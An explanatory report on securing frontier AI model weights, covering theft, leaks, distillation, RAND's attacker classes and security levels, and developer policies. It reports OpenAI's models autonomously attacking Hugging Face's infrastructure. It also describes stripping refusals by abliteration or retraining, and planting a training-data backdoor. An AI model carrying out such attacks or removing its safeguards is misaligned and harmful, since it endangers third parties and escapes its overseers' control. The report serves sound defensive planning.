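# Cybersecurity risk assessment and secure working environments for developing advanced AI

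## What a developer protects and how it can get out

Cybersecurity in advanced AI development means protecting a developer's trained models, source code, training data and research documents against theft, tampering and unapproved publication. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, spend heavily to train the most capable models, and the result is a set of files. In a cybersecurity risk assessment, a developer works out who might want those files, how they could get them and how much damage would follow. A secure working environment is the combination of networks, buildings, machines and access rules within which staff train, test and store the models.

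### Weights, checkpoints and their size

The most valuable files hold the model weights. A language model is a very long calculation that turns input text into output text, and the weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in it that training has adjusted. Anyone with the weights, a description of the order in which the calculation uses them (the architecture) and enough hardware can run the model.

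Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail during the run. Developers therefore save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crash erases hours of work rather than the whole run. Each checkpoint is a working model, and a late one is nearly as capable as the finished product, so securing the final file protects very little if last week's checkpoints are left on a research cluster.

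The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the number of bytes that each one takes up:

one trillion parameters × 1 byte = one trillion bytes = 1 terabyte

At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the same model fills two terabytes. At half a byte, which reduces quality somewhat, it fills 500 gigabytes. A checkpoint for resuming training is bigger because it also holds the training algorithm's working values. In a common set-up, these add twelve bytes per parameter, so the checkpoint for the two-terabyte model is 14 terabytes. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the extra 12 terabytes.

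The large size of model weights helps the defender somewhat. RAND, an American research institute, produced a study of weight security that supplies much of the field's vocabulary. The study (RAND, 2024) estimated that frontier models, the most capable of their time, reach terabytes, and argued that this makes copying them easier to notice or block. This is true of copying over a monitored network connection, but less true of copying by someone in the server room, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

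### Why a copy is worth so much

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures describe models from 2023, but the size of the gap matters more than the exact ratio. Rebuilding a model takes data, chips, techniques and staff, while someone with a copy needs only its architecture and chips to run it on. RAND's researchers thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

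A copy of the weights also comes without most of the developer's safeguards. On its own servers, a developer can filter requests and answers, see what each customer is doing and close accounts, but none of these controls come with the file. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, put the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI published in August 2026, at a few thousand dollars of computing. Editing the weights can also suppress refusals, a method practitioners call abliteration. Anthropic's researchers tried it on GLM-5.3 and found that the refusals weakened while the model still performed most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari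 (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

Nobody can take back a published copy of a model. Hadley (2026) pointed out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, while a downloadable file stays with everyone who has downloaded it. People adapt the file, rename it and build it into other products, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that tracing the resulting versions is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. RAND concluded that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Developers therefore have to do nearly all of the protective work before a model gets out.

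### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

All of the above concerns confidentiality, which means that only people with permission can read information. An outsider who copies a checkpoint breaks confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody alters information without permission. An employee can break integrity without stealing anything, by slipping doctored examples into the training data so that the finished model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Availability means that people with permission can use information when they need it. An attacker who encrypts a training cluster's storage and demands a ransom breaks availability.

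These goals conflict. Keeping weights on a machine with no connections would greatly improve confidentiality, but customers expect to reach a commercial model at any hour through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. RAND named this expectation as a serious constraint on how far a developer can isolate a model.

RAND's researchers confined their study to the confidentiality of weights, while granting that integrity, availability and a developer's other secrets matter too. They chose weights partly because weights bring together everything that went into training, and partly because they are more feasible to protect. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights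 are large, and most people who use them in their work only need to send the model requests and get answers, not read the whole file. These seem like good reasons to start with the weights, but weaker reasons to study only the weights, since a rival who learns how a developer trained its model may have less need of the file.

### Theft, release and distillation

A model's abilities can leave a developer in four quite different ways, which public discussion often runs together.

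In a secret theft, somebody copies the weights and keeps them. The original file stays in place, so the developer may never notice, and a thief who wants an advantage over rivals has good reason to keep quiet. Few cases are publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The story covers letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. The short public record is only weak evidence that weights are safe, because a successful secret theft would not appear in it.

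An unauthorised release is the publication of weights against the developer's wishes, whether by an outside thief, an employee or a partner who had legitimate access. RAND counted at least one such leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two. A state that steals weights probably already has skilled hackers and plenty of chips. A release makes the model available to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it, though they still need hardware to run it. A theft can become a release if the thief publishes the file or somebody steals it again.

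An approved open-weight release gives the same people the same kind of file as a leak, but the developer chooses to release it and so has time to prepare. Zhipu, which operates outside China as Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Open release also has benefits to weigh against the risk. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights broaden defensive capability and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was investigating a break-in, the guardrails on leading closed models blocked its analysts' work because it looked like an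 attack, so the company turned to open-weight models.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers ability without transferring any weights. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they can also do it with a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. By Anthropic's count, they ran more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic made the attribution itself and competes with all three companies, although it says that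 industry partners corroborated some of the attribution.

Securing the weight file would not have stopped this, because the distillers used the same access as paying customers. Defending against distillation requires checking who opens an account and spotting thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill. Unlike someone who steals the weights, the distiller gets a new model whose quality depends on the sampled answers and the distiller's own training, which the distiller still has to pay for. But Anthropic argues that a model built this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so in that respect the outcome resembles a theft.

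### Attacks on AI systems and attacks by them

"AI cybersecurity" can mean protecting an AI system from hackers or protecting everyone else from an AI system that hacks. These risks are separate because one model can be worth stealing even if it can't hack, while another can do damage through its developer's servers without ever leaving them. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure in July 2026. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, though nobody had stolen anything from the company.

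The better a model is at hacking, the more harm the theft of its weights could do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) from start to finish without human help. It kept the model from general release and gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). This was meant to give defenders a head start, which depended on nobody else having the weights. Anyone who stole them in the first week would have had the same ability while most of those flaws were still unfixed.

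The head start lasted about five months. Kumari reports that in a benchmark of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. In another test, a smaller version of the Chinese model was given public information about two known flaws and chained them into an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. Anthropic ran both tests, and GLM-5.3 is a competitor's product, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did its own assessment and also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

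For hacking ability, preventing the theft of a model currently seems to delay access by only about five months, because an equivalent model is then free to download. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a similar lag in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with the best open-weight model of June 2026 performing about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February. The delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to patch, and AISI treats it as time to act before such ability is available without the same safeguards. A stolen model that hacks well could also help whoever obtains it break into another developer, or into the same one again.

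### Action 6 of the G7 code

The G7 governments (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) set out what they expect of developers in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It appeared on 30 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The code is voluntary, and the governments describe it as a living document that they will revise. It contains eleven actions. The sixth is about security, and it calls for investment in physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards across the whole life of a system, which may include securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. In more detail, developers should:

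- perform an assessment of cybersecurity risks, and adopt policies and technical and institutional solutions that make a system's security "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved";
- require that staff store and work with model weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access", to reduce the risks of "unsanctioned release" and of unauthorised access;
- run a vulnerability management process (a routine for finding and fixing weaknesses), and regularly review security measures so that they stay at a high standard and still suit the risks;
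- establish a robust programme for detecting insider threats, in line with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets, for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased weights.

The second item covers both theft and unauthorised release. It applies to working with weights as well as storing them, which matters because weights that hundreds of researchers use every day are much harder to guard than weights on a backup disk. An open-weight release that the developer has approved falls outside the item. Distillation doesn't fit well either, because the distiller never touches the weights. Action 2, on monitoring for misuse after deployment, seems to cover it better. The system's own hacking ability comes under Action 1, which lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to test for, in secure environments and at "several checkpoints", meaning moments for testing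 rather than saved copies.

What Action 6 requires depends almost entirely on the word "appropriate". The governments did not specify what type of attacker a developer must be able to stop or set a test for whether an environment is secure. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, turned the action into a questionnaire in its *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), but let companies describe their measures in their own words. A developer can therefore follow the code and still be vulnerable to the most capable thieves. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* describes a late 2026 Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, probably too low to stop a sophisticated state operation. Reuters could not verify the report, according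 to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods.

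## How a cybersecurity risk assessment is done

To decide what security is "appropriate", a developer has to compare very different dangers, such as a foreign intelligence service copying its weights and an employee posting a strategy document online. A risk assessment puts them on a common scale. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry consortium's standard, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. Multiplied out, this gives:

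attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds = losses per year

losses per year × cost of each loss = expected loss per year

The Open Group insists on probabilities because a list of possible events doesn't help much in setting priorities. Soldiers could storm a data centre and a researcher could click on a malicious link, but a manager with a limited budget needs to know how likely each event is.

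*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the US government's standards agency, sets out the steps in order. The assessor lists assets and their value, then identifies threats, vulnerabilities and potential impact, and finally makes a written record of each risk. A developer can split the vulnerability step in two, first listing every route to an asset and then judging how feasible each route is for each attacker. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* includes a full worked example of both steps for model weights. The developer then compares the results with the controls it already has, decides what to do, and reviews the decision later.

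### Listing the assets

The asset list covers everything worth stealing, including finished weights, checkpoints, training code, research documents and the keys that unlock encrypted files. For each asset, it records the location, the number of copies, who can read it and who is responsible for it. Copies are easy to miss, since a researcher's forgotten test folder may hold one. RAND considered five environments where weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public API, and servers that another organisation runs.

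No asset list is complete. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, estimated in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that computer systems have millions of physical and conceptual components, and that their owners have never heard of around 98% of them. Many of those components could undermine the system's security if they failed. A developer should therefore assume that some attacks will come through something that isn't on the list.

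### Naming the attackers

RAND classifies attackers by their resources, whoever they are and whatever they want. It has five classes of operational capacity (OC):

| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
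| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

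The OC levels classify operations, so the same intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimated that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer therefore has to consider how much a state wants the developer's model as well as how capable that state is.

Insiders are hard to place in this scheme. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has inside access. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar level of investment, though it acknowledged that the necessary measures only partly overlap.

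### Listing the attack vectors

RAND's list has 38 attack vectors, in nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in an encryption product |
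| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the server run code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the developer's own software uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

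RAND's researchers looked for evidence that somebody had used each vector successfully against a real system. They also kept vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts had seen in use but couldn't document publicly. The list covers only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has a separate list of 44 vectors for research know-how.

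Each category is a separate way in, so strong defenses in one don't make up for weak defenses in another. A developer that installs every software fix on all its machines within an hour of release could still lose its model weights if an attacker bribes an engineer.

### Judging how feasible each attack is

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its feasibility estimates. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security for governments, and the rest came from the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. The experts gave first estimates, commented on the tentative scores RAND derived from those estimates, and then debated the scores in workshops. RAND rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker if attackers of that class were known to have carried it out.

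The final scores are rough averages. Some experts gave only ranges or comments, and most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so some scores are probably based on far fewer than 32 opinions.

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80%. These three vectors have very different patterns:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
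|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw for which a fix exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of exploiting a flaw that the vendor has already fixed, because many organisations are slow to install updates and free or cheap toolkits probe for known flaws automatically. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The vendor had issued the fix more than two years earlier. Installing updates promptly is fairly cheap and helps against every class of attacker.

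The rating for bribery rises from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3. A lone hacker with $10,000 has little to offer a well-paid engineer, but a syndicate with $1 million might have enough. Software updates don't prevent bribery, so a developer has to reduce the number of people who could hand over the weights and monitor those who remain.

Only states are capable of an armed break-in, and even an OC4 operation has just a 20–40% chance of success. A developer that isn't planning to stop states can reasonably ignore it. RAND counted eight vectors of this kind, which score 1 for the first three classes of attacker and higher for at least one of the state classes, but its table contains nine. They include planting a spy among job applicants and using leverage over the whole organisation. A developer that plans to stop states needs defences against all of them.

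These scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available security, not the overall chance of losing the weights. A frontier developer should have better security than that. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even when other steps remained. An attacker who needs three steps in a row, each with a 70% chance of success, completes all three only 34% of the time. But if ten attackers each have a 10% chance, at least one succeeds 65% of the time. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true.

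The lowest score, 1, also covers a wide range of probabilities. RAND treated attacks with this score as infeasible when it matched defences to attackers, but their chance of success could be one in a million or nearly one in five. These are very different risks for an asset worth billions of dollars.

The experts agreed most about ordinary digital attacks by weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes. On AI-specific attacks, most of them agreed that nobody really knew. The table is therefore least reliable for the attackers who could do the most harm, and RAND gave several reasons to think it underestimates those attackers. Capable states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about. They also reuse tools they have already paid for, so an additional attack costs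 them less than building one from scratch would.

### Estimating harm and comparing it with existing controls

Assessors next estimate the size of the loss. The Open Group recommends adding up the loss by type, such as lost productivity plus legal costs, because the causes of loss interact in ways too complex for a simple formula. It also recommends estimating a range rather than a single figure. An estimate is accurate if the actual loss falls within the range.

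The Open Group measures risk from the viewpoint of the asset's owner, which is a serious problem when a breach harms others. If criminals use a stolen model to shut down hospitals, the developer might lose customers and face lawsuits, but the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend less on security than the public interest requires. RAND similarly argued that general security frameworks that let each organisation set its own requirements are reasonable when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own finances, but less so when its security affects everyone else.

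The developer then subtracts whatever its existing controls prevent. Some controls make a loss less frequent and others make it smaller. For published weights, nearly all of the useful controls make the loss less frequent. The developer also has to check that each control works in practice, which it can do with penetration tests, where hired hackers try to break in. Software can also help. AISI used frontier models and coding agents to search its own cloud systems for a limited time and found misconfigurations that it could then correct. The methods that took more human effort produced more useful results.

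For each remaining risk, managers can accept it, pay to reduce it, or buy insurance against part of the loss. Sometimes they can remove the asset instead. Deleting old checkpoints that nobody needs takes little effort and leaves fewer copies to guard.

### A worked risk register

A risk register is the document in which a developer records each risk, its estimated likelihood and impact, and the decision. Quinn and colleagues recommend registers partly so that senior managers can weigh cybersecurity against the company's other risks. Here is a register with two entries, in which **every figure and detail is invented**:

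| | Theft of weights | Leak of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | State intelligence agency | Employee |
| Route | Stolen administrator account | Files sent to a journalist |
| Chance in a year | 2% | 20% |
| Loss if it happens | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $400 million | $40 million |
| Existing controls | Encryption, hardware login keys | Access lists, download logs |
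| Decision | Add a second approval for access | Restrict the most sensitive folders |
| Person responsible | Head of infrastructure security | Head of research operations |
| Next review | In three months | In six months |

The document leak is ten times as likely, but the theft has ten times the expected loss, so the theft ranks first. Assessors can also use the register to judge whether a control is worth buying. Suppose a new control costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of theft. It would reduce the expected loss by $200 million, so it looks like a good buy.

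But nobody knows that the chance of theft is 2%. Suppose that the developer's advisers can only agree that it lies somewhere between 0.1% and 10%:

| Chance of theft in a year | Expected yearly loss from theft | Yearly saving from halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | $10 million |
| 2% | $400 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $2 billion | $1 billion |

At the bottom of the range, the document leak is the bigger risk and the new control wastes $40 million a year. At the top, the theft is 50 times as serious as the leak, and the control saves 20 times what it costs. The ranking of the two risks reverses at 0.2%, because 0.2% of $20 billion is $40 million.

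Quinn and colleagues describe more elaborate ways to handle such uncertainty. In a three-point estimate, the assessor gives a lowest, most likely and highest value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws thousands of random values from the ranges and produces a spread of possible losses. These methods improve on a single number because managers can see how wide the spread is. But they don't improve the inputs, so a simulation that starts with a guess of 0.1% to 10% will return a guess that is just as wide.

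### Why the probabilities are so uncertain

More experience won't quickly show how likely a theft is. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, a developer would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a theft. At 2% it would still have an 82% chance, and at 10% a 35% chance, so ten years without a theft does little to show which estimate is right. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 0.2%, the industry would need about 1,500 developer-years without a theft, which would take five companies 300 years.

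This also assumes that companies notice every theft. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Another weakness is that The Open Group's method assumes the factors in its calculation are independent, when failures can be correlated. If two controls each fail 10% of the time, and do so independently, they fail together only 1% of the time. But if half of each control's failures come from the same cause, such as a stolen administrator account that can switch off both, they fail together about 5% of the time, and the developer is roughly five times as exposed as it thought. Entries in a risk register can also be correlated. A leaked document that describes how the company stores its weights makes theft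 of those weights more likely, so it would be a mistake to treat the leak as a $200 million problem.

Rare, very large losses also dominate the averages. The hypothetical $20 billion loss could be the average of a 90% chance of losing $2 billion and a 10% chance of losing $182 billion. Over 90% of the average would then come from the unlikely outcome, which the developer knows least about. The company would lose nothing in most years and then face a loss that might destroy it, but an expected loss of $400 million a year makes the theft look like a regular expense that it could budget for.

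### Planning against a chosen attacker

A developer can assess risk without estimating yearly probabilities. RAND describes its framework as a tool for working out what it would probably take to protect a given asset from an attacker of a given capability. The developer first picks the attacker and then builds defences to match. To support this, RAND's five security levels correspond to the five attacker classes.

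I think this reply mostly succeeds for engineering.

A team can design and test a system against a specified attacker, such as ten professionals with $1 million and several months, but not against a probability of 2% a year. Specifying the attacker also avoids the false precision of the risk register, since the defences don't change when somebody revises a guess from 2% to 1%.

The developer still has to estimate likelihood and harm when it chooses which attacker to plan against. Planning against OC5 costs far more than planning against OC3, and the extra money is only worth spending if a top-priority state operation is likely enough and harmful enough. RAND states that its levels don't imply what security a developer ought to have. The feasibility scores are also probabilities, so the table involves guesswork just as the risk register does. Even after choosing an attacker, the developer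 still doesn't know whether to spend its next $50 million on guards, software or staff vetting.

A sensible compromise is to design defenses against a chosen attacker and use the risk register to find break-even points. The hypothetical $50 million control pays for itself if the yearly chance of theft is above 0.5%, so managers only have to decide whether the chance is above or below that, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact number. Anthropic has admitted that its protections are not sufficient against state hackers using advanced methods, and a company in that position would find it hard to argue confidently that the chance is below 0.5%.

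### How AI-assisted attackers change the estimates

RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, when attackers had much weaker AI tools. RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks. It didn't mark the discovery of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. This now looks like an omission, since AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could do work of this kind that would take human professionals days.

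According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability doubled about every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and the next two leading models beat that trend. AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts.

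These results don't translate directly into a higher chance of theft. A frontier developer with a good security team is a much harder target than AISI's simulated networks, which had no active defenders and where the models started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The longest tasks were also few in number.

Even so, AI weakens a link that RAND's attacker classes depend on, between an attacker's budget and its skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, reports that a long attempt at a 32-step attack cost roughly $85 with a leading closed model from a few months earlier and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. An amateur with RAND's $1,000 budget could pay for 11 attempts with the first or 21 with the second. Neither model could reliably finish the attack, so for now the models' ability limits the amateur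 more than money does. Richer attackers also benefit, because they can pay for more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each time a model's computing power was multiplied by the same factor, it got further through the attack by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off.

AI helps attackers much more with some vectors than with others. It makes it easier to exploit flaws that a company has been slow to fix, and it leaves the company less time to install fixes. It helps less with bribing an engineer, and almost not at all with an armed break-in. A crude way to update RAND's table is to give each class of attacker the score of the next class up, but only for digital attacks. RAND's scores for finding and exploiting individual zero-days are 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 from OC1 to OC5, so a lone professional hacker would now score 4 instead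 of 2. The true change could be smaller or larger, but a developer whose defences fail this test is relying on attackers being no more capable than they were in 2024.

AI also increases the number of attempts, which the feasibility scores don't account for. None of the five classes describes a developer's own model acting as the attacker, as OpenAI's models did against Hugging Face. Such a model may already have an insider's access to code and computing power without having to bribe anyone or spend money.

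An annual review is therefore too slow. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows nearly sixfold in a year. By AISI's measure, open-weight models also now catch up faster than the six to ten months they needed through most of 2025. Before the next annual review, attackers could be running models on their own machines that match the most restricted models of the year before. A developer would do better to reopen its risk register whenever a model appears that is much better at hacking, and again when the weights of a comparable model are published.

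## Choosing how much protection a model needs

After deciding which attacker to plan against, a developer has to choose the locks, software and rules to protect its model. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, guide this choice. Company policies and the European Union's code for AI developers both refer to RAND's work, but they differ on which models need strong protection and how firmly a developer must commit to providing it.

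### The five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attacker that a system can stop. It then lists the controls that its experts thought such a system would need as a minimum:

| Level | What a system at this level can do | Some controls that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Login with more than a password; a log of access to sensitive files; basic security training |
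| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys for logging in; compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; decoys that reveal intruders |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the host machine during processing; vetting of investors |
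| SL5 | Plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everybody who enters; protection for executives |

Each level keeps all the controls of the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may have a large stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. If eight layers each failed one time in ten, and the failures were unrelated, all eight would fail once in 100 million attempts. That figure is unrealistic because real layers share staff and suppliers, which makes their failures related.

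The exact wording of the security levels matters. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. For SL5, RAND drops the word "likely" and says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to provide that level of protection.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued over the details of SL3. They disagreed about the basics of the levels above SL3. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

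A developer can also have every control on the list and still fall short of the level, for example by overlooking a spare copy of the weights. RAND presents the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not as a compliance regime.

### Tying protection to what a model can do

A weak model is of very little use to a thief, so guarding every model against foreign states would waste money. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they bring in stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as a set of if-then commitments. If a model becomes able to help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, the developer must introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and the theft of its weights.

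Developers have to forecast which threshold their next models will cross, because security takes longer to build than a model takes to train. RAND thought that some SL5 measures would need years, so a developer that waits for test results before starting work will be late. The weights also exist from the first checkpoint onwards, so a model could cross a threshold before the developer has tested it, while the weights are on a cluster with last year's security.

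Anthropic did this in 2025. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began putting its ASL-3 standard in place when its newest model didn't yet need it, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under the standard. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale, and its numbers don't match RAND's. One part of the standard covers misuse, and another covers keeping outsiders from obtaining the weights.

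In October 2024, Anthropic described its planned security controls in a non-binding outline, which it keeps on its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody would have permanent, high-level access to weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm it on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. They would then receive temporary access with the fewest permissions possible. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. Staff computers would run only approved software, and fake weight files would serve as bait for intruders.

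In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the standard. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons scenarios it worried about require many people to have an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing weights made little difference.

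This argument is fair if the insider who steals the weights keeps them private, but it fails if the insider publishes them, because everybody then has an unguarded model at once. It also means that ASL-3 is a weaker standard than SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as syndicates.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic used to make a much firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that the company had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

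The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of its four thresholds bear on the theft of weights:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
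|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts whom a team needs to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete ambitious security research projects; record and analyse all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls that hold even against the chief executive |

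The remaining threshold concerns sabotage by the AI system itself. None of the four thresholds covers hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous only because it can break into computers doesn't trigger anything in the table. This gap is surprising because the company held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release over its hacking ability.

Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if its models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress might double, compared with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. A company whose models do much of its research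 could therefore remain below the threshold for some time.

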